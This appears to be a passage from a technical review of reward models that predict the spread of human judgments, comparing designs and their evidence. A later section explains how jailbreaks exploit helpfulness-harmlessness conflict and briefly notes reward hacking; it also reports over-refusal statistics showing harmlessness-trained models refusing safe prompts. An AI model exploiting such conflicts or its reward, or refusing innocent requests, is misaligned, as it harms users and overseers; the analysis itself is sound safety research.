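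A vote share records disagreement, but a Bradley-Terry model can express it only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. A small gap may therefore mean that the raters are firmly divided or that the responses are nearly equal in quality. When Zhang and colleagues trained the HelpSteer2 model on every individual rating, the gap shrank by more than half even where the raters agreed, from 1.57 to 0.68 when they agreed on a preference and from 0.86 to 0.34 when they agreed on a tie.

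### How much the average user loses

A developer might still argue that a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, so what matters is whether that answer is good on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much average value RLHF can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, half the value they could have had.

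The results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, on a scale of values from 0 to 1. At β = 1, a rater picks a perfect response over a worthless one 73% of the time, and at β = 5 they do so 99% of the time. If each user gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

in some cases. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. More reliable raters make the worst case worse, which is odd at first sight. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that as choices become more reliable they reveal less about how strongly people care. A rater who always picks the better response gives the same vote for a tiny difference as for a huge one.

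Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to an earlier version of itself, as it does in practice. Nash learning, which trains the chatbot directly to win comparisons without first turning them into scores, achieves the minimum.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues give the main reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, in which the developer caps extreme scores, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the chatbot would have written before RLHF. With no mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In the paper's lay summary, they concede that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but describe that loss as moderate unless the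 mismatch is extreme.

This is a good defence of RLHF as a way of serving the average user, and it weakens the case that diverse preferences alone make RLHF fail. It doesn't help much if a developer wants to find contested responses. A reward model could lead to a chatbot with nearly the best possible average value and still give the same scores to two responses that everyone finds equally good as to two that sharply divide people.

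Shirali and colleagues also take average value as the goal, and offer some evidence that ordinary training often comes close to it. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and relabelled each pair in HH-RLHF according to one type chosen at random. A standard reward model trained on these anonymous labels agreed with the average of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. So the errors from Borda count were fairly rare in this experiment, although three simulated length preferences are an easy test.

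Using only labels on which all three types agreed raised agreement to 93.9%. This works because the odds multiply. If one rater values b at 3 more than a and another values b at 1 less than a, the odds that both pick b rather than both picking a are e^3 × e^−1 = e^2. Half of that exponent is 1, the average difference in value.

But this method requires a label from every type of user on every pair, and it discards the pairs on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons must discard those pairs to reliably find the policy that is best on average. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type instead, which takes more resources. They also acknowledge that using the average is a social and policy choice, and that a developer might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged users.

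If the developer knows something about the users, the chatbot can give different groups different answers. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method for doing this that learns from one comparison per user. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix of responses.

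## How a reward model predicts a spread

A reward model that predicts a spread differs from a single-score model mainly in its last layer and its loss. Its last layer outputs a description of how judgments will vary instead of one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, fitted Llama-2-7B with three different last layers. The first has one output for a score, the second has two for a mean and a variance, and the third has ten for a set of probabilities.

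A polarised response shows how the designs differ. Suppose half the raters would give a response a 1 out of 5 and the other half would give it a 5. The mean is 3, a score no rater would give, and the standard deviation is 2. A single-score model trained on these ratings would still output 3.

### A mean and a variance

The simplest design treats judgments of a response as a bell curve (a normal distribution). The reward model outputs the mean μ and a second number that it converts into a positive standard deviation, σ. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response a to response b is the chance that a random draw from a's curve exceeds a random draw from b's:

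P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ of a − μ of b) / √(σ² of a + σ² of b))

Here Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. The idea goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. As with the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is −log of the predicted probability of the rater's choice.

Suppose response a has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and response b has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 1, divided by √5, is 0.45, which gives a 67% chance that the rater picks a. The loss is 0.40 if the rater picks a and 1.12 if the rater picks b. If both standard deviations were 0.5, the model would predict a 92% chance for a, and the losses would be 0.08 and 2.54. When 67 of 100 raters choose a, the average loss is 0.63 with the wide spreads and 0.89 with the narrow ones, so training favours the wide ones.

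*Distributional preference learning*, as Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach, uses the predicted variance σ² as its warning for a single response. For a whole dataset, it uses the explained share:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

If the means of different responses have a variance of 1 and the average predicted variance is 3, r² is 0.25. The other 75% of the variation is attributed to hidden context.

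Siththaranjan and colleagues say that the variance represents variation from hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data, rather than the model's own ignorance. But the loss does not separate the two when data is limited. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a similar design and notes that training lowers the variance on pairs the model predicts correctly and raises it on pairs it gets wrong. A wide spread may therefore mark a response that is hard for the model to judge.

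A bell curve also has the wrong shape for the polarised response. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, it puts 38% of judgments between 2 and 4, where there are none, and 32% below 1 or above 5, outside the rating scale. The mismatch is worse when the curve is fitted to comparisons. Suppose the response is compared with five others that everyone rates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It wins half its comparisons against the middle three. Counting ties as half a win, it wins 75% against the worst and 25% against the best. The bell curve centred on 3 that best fits these results has a standard deviation of about 3.8, nearly double the true one.

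Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional preference learning in a simulation where the "responses" were numbers from 0 to 1. A number below 0.8 was worth its face value in every context, while a higher number was worth double its face value in half the contexts and zero in the other half. The model correctly predicted wide spreads above 0.8, so the spread worked as a warning, although the model's predicted values were wrong. This was an easy test because the model read a single number and no text.

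### Probabilities on ten values

The categorical version of distributional preference learning drops the bell curve. The model outputs ten probabilities, one for each of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 (0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on). To predict a comparison, it goes through all 100 combinations of a value for a and a value for b, and adds up the probabilities of those in which a's value is higher. Ties count half:

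loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ P(a has value i) × P(b has value j) × (1 if i > j, ½ if i = j, 0 if i < j)

The warning is again the variance of the predicted distribution.

This design can represent the polarised response exactly, with a probability of 0.5 on the lowest value and 0.5 on the highest. The variance is then 0.25, the largest possible on this scale. The model can also reproduce the response's 50% win rate against both weak and strong responses, which a bell curve can only approximate.

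It is less clear whether training produces those two peaks. The loss uses only the order of the ten values, so the data never test the assumption that they are evenly spaced, and the variance depends on that spacing. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that training was more stable with a small entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities evenly. The bonus is 0.23 for a flat distribution and 0.07 for two equal peaks. These amounts are small compared with losses of around 0.69, but the bonus favours blurring the peaks and also widens the distributions for responses that nobody disagrees about.

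*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach, in which the difference between two scores is assumed to follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a scale of 1. A single-score model therefore already has a built-in spread, but it is the same for every pair.

### Using ties and the strength of preferences

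Both versions of distributional preference learning reduce each judgment to a win or a loss. When two responses have equal means, the mean-and-variance loss is 0.69 whatever the standard deviations are, so a pair that splits raters evenly provides no direct evidence about the spread. Zhang and colleagues' model also outputs a mean and a variance, but they train it on every rater's label, including ties and whether a preference is slight or significant.

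The reward model predicts a bell curve for the difference in reward between the two responses. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The curve therefore gives a probability for each of the five labels, and the loss (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far these probabilities are from the shares of raters who chose each label.

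The table shows the loss for two pairs when both responses have the same mean. It leaves out the correlation described below and the small adjustments Zhang and colleagues make to keep training stable.

| Standard deviation of each response | Two raters significantly prefer each side | All four raters call a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.38 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.96 |

Training now widens the spread when raters are firmly split and narrows it when they agree on a tie.

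Zhang and colleagues also allow for the fact that a rater will judge two similar responses similarly. During training, they treat the two scores as correlated, with the correlation ρ set to the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. The variance of the difference becomes

σ² of a + σ² of b − 2ρ × σ of a × σ of b

For example, two polarising responses that give the same controversial advice can each have a standard deviation of 2 and still tie. If the correlation ρ between their scores is 1, the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, which is consistent with a tie. Without the correlation, fitting the ties would push both predicted spreads down.

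The warning applies to a pair and is

|μ of a − μ of b| − λ × (σ of a + σ of b)

where Zhang and colleagues choose λ using 500 pairs set aside for the purpose. A low value signals a diverging pair. With λ at 0.5, a pair with a mean gap of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 scores −0.5. But two responses with equal means and standard deviations of 0.5, which raters would mostly call a tie, also score −0.5. A larger λ separates these cases, at the cost of paying less attention to the gap.

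The formula leaves out the correlation because nobody knows the share of ties for a new pair. The two responses with the same controversial advice will therefore trigger the warning even though raters don't disagree about which is better. The warning would be wrong about the pair, although both responses are contested.

The fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 also help determine the size of the spread. Plain comparisons cannot do this because, as Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all predicted win rates unchanged. With fixed thresholds, doubling everything would change the predicted share of ties. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a related method that trains chatbots directly on comparisons. Known margins can determine the scale for a prompt, although a single comparison per prompt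 is not enough.

### Two quality bars

Fang and colleagues fix the scale in another way. Their model also outputs a mean and a variance, but it trains jointly on the vote share for each pair of responses and on two yes-or-no labels for each response. The labels record whether the response's quality clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar, which places it below both bars, between them or above both. The loss for the labels is −log of the model's predicted probability of that placement.

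The shares of judgments above two thresholds are enough to determine a bell curve. Suppose the thresholds are at 2 and 4 on the five-point scale, with 84% of judgments above the lower one and 16% above the higher one. In a bell curve, these shares put the thresholds one standard deviation either side of the mean, so the mean must be 3 and the standard deviation 1. For the polarised response, the same 50% of judgments are above both thresholds. No bell curve fits this exactly, and the model can only come closer by making the standard deviation ever larger. The high variance would be a warning, but its size would mean very little.

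Fang and colleagues based the labels on one score for each response, taken from another reward model or an LLM judge rather than a panel of raters, and set the bars at chosen percentiles of those scores. A response that sharply divides people therefore gets the same kind of label as any other. Only the vote shares in the training data record disagreement, so the spread partly measures how hard it is to predict another model's score from the text.

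### A classifier over ratings

For HelpSteer2, where raters scored each response separately, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. The loss is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between the predicted probabilities and the shares of raters who gave each rating. They pick the better of two responses by comparing the average predicted ratings.

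This design represents the polarised response exactly, and its scale is known because it comes from the raters. The warning is the probability of a 1 times the probability of a 5. This product is 0.25, its maximum, for the polarised response, 0.04 if the ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, and 0 if everyone gives a 3. To find contested prompts, Zhang and colleagues average the product over responses from five chatbots.

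The product is easy to interpret as the chance that one randomly chosen rater gives a 1 and another gives a 5, but it ignores the ratings in between. If half the raters give a response a 1 and the other half give it a 4, the warning is 0, although most people would call that response contested. The measure can miss a strong disagreement when a rater rarely uses the ends of the scale.

A model could also learn to predict the variance of the ratings directly, without predicting their distribution. But a few ratings give a poor estimate of the variance. Three raters of the polarised response will all agree a quarter of the time, giving an observed variance of 0. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models trained on the whole distribution often followed the observed variance more closely than models trained on the variance itself, and attributed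 this to the variance-trained models fitting noise. However, direct prediction did slightly better on one measure for a dataset of offensive language.

### Quantiles

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes a reward model that outputs quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the score that 90% of judgments fall below. The loss that teaches a model to predict quantiles is called the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q, a target share τ and an actual rating y, it is

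- τ × (y − q) if the rating is above the prediction
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the rating is below it

For the 0.9 quantile, a prediction of 3 has a loss of 1.8 if the rating is 5 and 0.2 if the rating is 1. An underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size, so training moves the prediction to the point where 90% of ratings are below it.

For the polarised response, the loss is lowest at 1 for every quantile below 0.5 and at 5 for every quantile above it. At 0.5, every prediction from 1 to 5 gives the same loss. Dorka's model predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, so ideally nine would be at 1, nine at 5, and one somewhere between. The jump from 1 to 5 around the middle quantile shows that the ratings form two groups.

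The full model predicts 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and safety, using separate linear layers on top of a frozen language model. A second network weights the attributes based on the prompt and takes their weighted average at each quantile. Dorka trains this second network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Averaging the predictions for different attributes can hide a conflict between objectives. If a dangerous answer has a predicted helpfulness of 1 and a predicted safety of 0 at every quantile, on a scale from 0 to 1, then with equal weights the combined prediction is 0.5 at every quantile. That looks like perfect agreement that the answer is mediocre. Dorka calls the combined result a mixture of distributions, but a true mixture would have half its judgments at 0 and half at 1. To see the conflict, a developer would have to compare the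 attributes before averaging them.

The closest Dorka comes to a warning for contested responses is a risk-averse score, the average of −e^(−λr) over the predicted scores r, which penalises low scores heavily. On the 0 to 1 scale with λ = 1, the polarised response gets −0.68 and a response that everyone rates 0.5 gets −0.61. But a response that everyone rates 0.38 also gets −0.68, so the score doesn't distinguish a divisive response from one that is just slightly worse. The distance between a high and a low quantile would be a more natural warning.

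Dorka also did not compare the quantiles with rater disagreement. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better response in a pair, the model scored 91.2 and a similar model without quantiles scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that the gain comes from handling conflicting labels better, but did not test this. In another test, a chatbot trained on the risk-averse score got higher low-end quantiles than one trained on the average. The reward model used in training also predicted those quantiles, so the result shows that the training worked as intended, but not that raters found fewer answers terrible.

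The training data also make it harder to interpret the predicted spread as rater disagreement. Dorka leaves training on raters' raw, conflicting labels to future work, and some of the datasets contain ratings by language models. Each response has one score per attribute, so the quantiles describe how scores vary among responses that the frozen language model represents similarly. Rater disagreement can contribute to that variation, as can real differences in quality that the model's representations don't capture.

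### Sampling scores by diffusion

Image generators often use diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang et al., September 2026) applies the same method to scores. During training, the researchers mix a known score with a random amount of noise and have a small network predict the noise from the noisy score and the text. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Different starting noise can lead to different scores, so repeating this 32 times gives a sample of the predicted distribution.

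This can produce two peaks even though squared error usually favours averages. Suppose the polarised response's ratings are rescaled from 1 and 5 to −1 and +1, and score and noise have equal weight in the mix. If the noisy score is 0.5, the original was +1 about 80% of the time, so the network's best prediction of the original is 0.61. This prediction pulls the sample towards the upper peak, and the pull gets stronger as the noise decreases. A sample that starts low enough will end up at −1.

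To detect a contested response, a developer can compute the variance of the samples, or sort them into the five rating levels and check whether they form separate groups. Wang and colleagues use the second method to decide whether an output has several peaks. For a pair, they calculate the share p of samples in which one response beats the other and measure uncertainty as 1 − |2p − 1|. This reaches its maximum of 1 whenever each response wins half the samples, so it can't distinguish raters who agree that the two are equally good from raters who are evenly split over which is better. It is better suited to deciding when not to trust the reward model.

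A bell curve cannot represent several peaks, but ten probabilities or 19 quantiles can both describe the polarised response, so Wang and colleagues go too far in arguing that earlier designs cannot. They are more convincing when they object that ten values are coarse, and that a quantile model, because it fits each quantile separately, can put its 0.4 quantile below its 0.3 quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) offers another way to avoid choosing a shape in advance. Its network assigns a number to every possible score and converts those numbers into probabilities.

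Flexibility doesn't guarantee that the samples match the raters. At each step, the sampler predicts with and without the text and multiplies the difference by seven. This technique, called guidance, is common in image generation, but the spread of the samples may differ from the spread the network learned. Like Dorka's, the main version predicts 19 attributes and averages them into a final score, which may hide a conflict between helpfulness and safety. Unlike Dorka, Wang and colleagues compare its helpfulness and correctness samples with repeated human ratings.

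A second version trains on comparisons, and its peaks are harder to interpret. Comparisons come without scores, so Wang and colleagues assign +0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the rejected one, and add a Bradley-Terry loss to keep the preferred response ranked higher. A polarising response that wins half its comparisons will have targets at both +0.5 and −0.5, but so will a dull response that beats a worse one and loses to a better one. Two peaks may therefore reflect a mixed record of wins and losses rather than disagreement between two groups of raters.

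### High variance and two peaks

Variance measures how far apart judgments are, while peaks show whether they gather in separate places. The two can rank responses in opposite orders.

| Ratings of one response | Variance | Chance of a 1 × chance of a 5 | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Half 1, half 4 | 2.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Spread evenly from 1 to 5 | 2 | 0.04 | None |
| 10% each at 1 and 5, 20% each at 2 and 4, 40% at 3 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1 |
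| Half 2, half 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The response in the last row has the lowest variance of the five, but its raters form two distinct groups. The response above it has a higher variance and a single peak, which could come from careless ratings or from raters who broadly agree but use the scale a little differently. A developer looking for such groups would examine the responses in the wrong order if they only looked at variance. For someone worried about a few people having a terrible experience, variance or the low end of the distribution is more useful than the number of peaks.

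Two peaks in the predicted spread suggest that hidden context splits the judgments, so it might be possible to find the cause and act on it, although the peaks don't identify it. Accidental errors in the judgments can also produce a second peak, so the size of the smaller peak matters.

A single peak does not rule out two camps either. If judgments within two camps of equal size follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the combined curve has two peaks only when the camps' centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Camps centred on 2 and 4 produce two peaks if the standard deviation within each is 0.8, but one broad peak if it is 1.1.

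## Helpfulness against harmlessness, and the link to jailbreaks

A predicted spread is easiest to test on a dataset where the researcher already knows why the judgments differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore pooled the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. They also tested whether a reward model that predicts a spread could resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse.

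### Hiding the criterion

The experiment used nine reward models, all fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. Three were trained on helpfulness judgments only, three on harmlessness judgments only, and three on both. In each group, one model predicted a single score, one predicted a mean and a variance, and one was categorical. The single-criterion models made two passes through their data and the combined models made one, so all nine had about the same number of training steps.

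The first attempt didn't work, for a reason given in the paper's appendix. The workers had asked for help in one part of HH-RLHF and tried to provoke bad behaviour in the other, so a reward model can infer the criterion from the prompt. The models trained on the pooled data scored answers to provocations by harmlessness and answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness. This is sensible for a reward model, but it left little hidden context to detect.

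To hide the criterion properly, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rejudge a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. For harmlessness, GPT-3.5 named the more harmful response and the researchers counted the other as the winner. Afterward, a request for a recipe could be judged on harmlessness, and a request for something dangerous could be judged on helpfulness.

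When GPT-3.5 and the human raters used the same criterion, they agreed on 63% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers about equally often, so GPT-3.5 did roughly as well as a second person. But this check doesn't cover GPT-3.5's task in the experiment, which was to judge how helpful the answers to provocations were and how harmful the answers to ordinary requests were. Two recipes will often be equally harmless, and a forced choice between them is close to random. A reward model may treat that randomness as hidden context too.

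The researchers therefore partly created the conflict they then detected. This is a reasonable way to test a detector, but a developer who pools comparisons as collected may get a much weaker signal.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show how much the match between prompt and criterion matters. From the same relabelled data, they built six training sets in which the criterion suited the type of prompt anywhere from always, as in the original HH-RLHF, to half the time. Although their reward models received the criterion as an input, those trained on the set where it always suited the prompt got just under 55% of mismatched test pairs right. In a mismatched pair, the model might have to rank two answers to a provocation by helpfulness. Accuracy on such pairs rose as mismatches became more common in training.

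A reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF thus learns very little about how helpful a dangerous answer is, and because it has hardly seen the two criteria conflict, it is unlikely to predict a wide spread. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect a similar problem wherever people judge answers to their own questions. Medical experts, for instance, will ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers.

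### What the explained share measures

A low explained share, r², means that the reward model puts much of the variation in judgments down to hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Under both designs, r² was clearly lowest for the combined data. In the mean-and-variance models, the share of variation attributed to hidden context was 11% for helpfulness, 23% for harmlessness, and 47% for the two combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that the method detects the hidden criterion without anyone pointing it out.

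An r² is informative only when compared with another r². In the table, 0.53 appears twice, once for a model trained on a single criterion and once for a model trained on two. A developer who gets 0.53 from a dataset of unknown origin therefore can't tell whether the raters had competing objectives. They would need a reference value from similar data with only one criterion. A developer who could sort the data by criterion to get that value would not need to detect that it is mixed.

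Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt also changes r², even though it changes none of the predicted choices. Suppose two prompts each have two responses, with means of 0 and 1 and a variance of 1 for every response. The variance of the four means is 0.25, so r² is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. If the model adds 4 to both means for the second prompt, the means are 0, 1, 4 and 5, their variance is 4.25, and r² is 0.81. Fang and colleagues showed that doubling every mean and standard deviation also leaves the predictions unchanged, but this doesn't affect r², which is a ratio. These shifts in score are more limited in the categorical model, whose values must lie between 0 and 1, and the similar pattern in both designs suggests that shifts are not the whole explanation. Still, small differences in r² shouldn't count for much.

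Finally, r² summarizes a whole dataset, so it doesn't show how the predicted variance is spread across responses. If the means have a variance of 1, an r² of 0.53 implies an average predicted variance of about 0.89. Every response could have a variance of 0.89, or a tenth of them could have a variance of 8.9 and the rest zero. The difference matters a great deal to a developer looking for contested answers. This experiment's evidence about single responses comes from the jailbreak test.

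### The argument about jailbreaks

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that some jailbreaks succeed by making a chatbot's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues connect this to hidden context. A harmful answer to such a prompt is often more helpful than a refusal, so a reward model trained on pooled judgments may score it higher, and a chatbot trained with that reward model will learn to give it. Because judgments of the harmful answer conflict, a reward model that predicts a spread of scores should predict a wide one for that answer. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range should then rank the safe answer above the harmful one.

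To test this, they took ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to the jailbreak prompts that Wei and colleagues had collected, which came with labels for good and bad behaviour. They kept the 187 pairs in which one chatbot's answer was safe and the other's was harmful. The jailbreak rate of a reward model is the share of these pairs in which it scores the harmful answer higher. Because a model could get a low rate by scoring everything badly, they also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of unseen helpfulness comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose.

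The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the 187 pairs.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Range | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 45–59% | 72.6% |
| Single-score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 2–8% | 49.5% |
| Single-score | Both | 25.1% | 19–32% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 24–37% | 68.4% |
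| Mean-and-variance, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 15–27% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 26–39% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 9–19% | 66.2% |

The jailbreak rate fell only when the researchers scored each answer by the 1% quantile of its predicted scores. When they used the predicted mean instead, both designs did slightly worse than the single-score model, though the difference is within sampling error.

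The mean-and-variance model made 38 harmful choices on the 187 pairs, 9 fewer than the ordinary single-score model's 47. This difference could easily be chance. The categorical model made 25, which is 22 fewer than the single-score model. That difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is hard to attribute to the choice of pairs. However, the intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and the paper gives a single figure for each model.

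Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% for the single-score model to 66.4% and 66.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so the models lost about a tenth of the single-score model's advantage over guessing. The categorical model's accuracy was already about 2 points lower before the quantile was applied.

### Does the conflict explain the harmful choices?

The first step of the argument holds only if harmful answers look more helpful than safe ones. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 98 of 187 pairs, just over half. We would expect a much higher figure if harmful answers were generally more helpful. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 7 pairs, so the two models must have ordered between 91 and 105 pairs differently. The two objectives therefore competed in roughly half of the pairs, and in much of the other half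 both models favoured the safe answer.

The comparison also can't show that hiding the criterion caused the 25.1% jailbreak rate. Any method that gives some weight to helpfulness will sometimes choose a helpful but harmful answer, even if every judgment is labeled with its criterion. A natural control would be to train one reward model per criterion, average their scores, and measure the jailbreak rate of the average. If that rate were also about 25%, the harmful choices would come from the weight on helpfulness, not from the pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention training separate models when the criterion is recorded, but did not include them in the comparison.

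Better evidence for the role of hidden context comes from scoring the same model in two ways. The categorical model made 60 harmful choices when scored by its mean and 25 when scored by its 1% quantile, so its predicted distributions must contain some information that separates safe answers from harmful ones, though it is less clear what that information is.

### How a low quantile reverses the order

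Suppose half of the judgments of each answer are about helpfulness and half are about harmlessness, on a scale from 0 to 10. A harmful answer gets a 9 for helpfulness and a 2 for harmlessness. A polite refusal that suggests a safe alternative gets a 4 and a 6. A flat refusal gets a 1 and a 9. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each answer's scores, and the 1% quantile of a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations).

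| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | −2.6 |
| Polite refusal | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | −4.3 |

The harmful answer has a mean half a point higher than the polite refusal, but its 1% quantile is much lower because the judgments of it are so far apart. A categorical model that put half its probability on each judgment would also rank the refusal higher by the 1% quantile, which would be the lower of the two judgments, 2 for the harmful answer and 4 for the refusal. In the one example that Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate in detail, the mean-and-variance model also gave the harmful answer a higher mean and a higher variance than the safe one, and the low quantile reversed the order.

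The flat refusal shows how the method can fail. Raters disagree about it even more than about the harmful answer, because those who care about helpfulness find it useless. Scoring by the low quantile then favours the harmful answer. A conflict between two criteria affects both answers in a pair, so a wide spread doesn't identify the harmful one. This scoring selects the answer whose worst judgment is least bad, which is the safe answer only if raters dislike harm more than they dislike being refused.

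This condition probably held on the 187 pairs, where the helpfulness-only model was almost indifferent between the safe and the harmful answers, while the harmlessness-only model favoured the safe answer in 180 pairs. But it may not hold in general. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small single-score models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, or both. On a benchmark of plainly dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer, the harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher in 96% of pairs and the helpfulness-only models did so in 0.2%. The two criteria were about equally firm there, in opposite directions. These percentages count wins and don't measure the size of the differences, so we can't tell from them which answer a low quantile would favour. They suggest, though,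 that the result from the 187 pairs could easily change with different requests and refusals.

### Caution or judgment

Using the low quantile may make a reward model cautious in general. A reward model that always preferred refusals would have a jailbreak rate of about 0%, and the harmlessness-only model comes close at 3.7%.

Helpfulness accuracy is meant to detect such a model, and it does detect the harmlessness-only one, which scores 49.5%, no better than guessing. But the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF mostly concern ordinary requests, where refusals are presumably rare. A reward model that favoured refusals only when a request sounded dangerous would score almost as well on this measure, even though it would frustrate people with innocent questions about poisons or knives.

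Detecting this kind of caution requires prompts that sound dangerous but are safe to answer. XSTest, a collection designed for this purpose, contains both such prompts and prompts that a chatbot should refuse. Tanwar and Atanasova report how often their models scored the right response higher.

| Training data | Prompts to refuse | Safe prompts to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
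| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness-only models were right on nearly every prompt that called for a refusal because they preferred refusals almost everywhere. Without the second column, they would look very good. Siththaranjan and colleagues have no equivalent of that column, so their results don't show whether their categorical model recognises harmful answers or gives low scores to anything that sounds risky.

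General caution could arise from the training data. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so a reward model trains on many similar examples and may predict narrow spreads for them. Detailed answers to strange prompts vary more, and the model may predict wide spreads for them because its training data contained few similar texts. Scoring by the 1% quantile would penalize an unusual answer whether its wide spread came from hidden context or from this lack of data.

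The same arithmetic also penalizes harmless but divisive answers. If a bold piece of advice has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and a bland one has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, their 1% quantiles are 2.3 and 2.7. Ranking by that quantile favors the bland advice, although the bold advice is harmless and raters like it much better on average. A developer who only wants to stop dangerous answers would probably not want this side effect.

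### From a reward model to a chatbot

The test only measures how reward models rank answers that two chatbots had already written. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a chatbot to give harmful answers if its reward model scores them higher, which is plausible, but they did not train a chatbot. During training, a chatbot tries many responses and learns to favour those the reward model overrates. It might find harmful answers with a narrow predicted spread, which a test on 187 fixed pairs wouldn't reveal. A chatbot might also do better than the test suggests, for example if it rarely produces harmful answers to begin with.

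*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* trains a chatbot with a penalty on responses whose reward scores are uncertain. Compared with a chatbot trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, this one improved for longer before its performance on test sets fell, and it had the highest win rate of the methods tested. This is some evidence that a spread can be useful during training. But the experiment was about reward hacking, where a chatbot exploits mistakes in its reward model, and a chatbot that stops doing this can still answer dangerous questions.

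The jailbreaks are also old and come from a single collection. Wei and colleagues assembled them in 2023 to test the chatbots of that time, and explained them partly by competing objectives. Jailbreaks that work in other ways may not create a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so there is no particular reason to expect the predicted spread to reveal them.

The test includes only prompts that jailbroke exactly one of the two chatbots, so it leaves out those that worked on both, which are presumably the most effective. The two answers in a pair also always come from different chatbots, so they differ in style as well as in safety. If one chatbot wrote most of the safe answers, a reward model that merely gave higher scores to that chatbot's style would appear to resist jailbreaks. Pairs of answers from the same chatbot would avoid this problem.

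### A set of reward models instead of a spread

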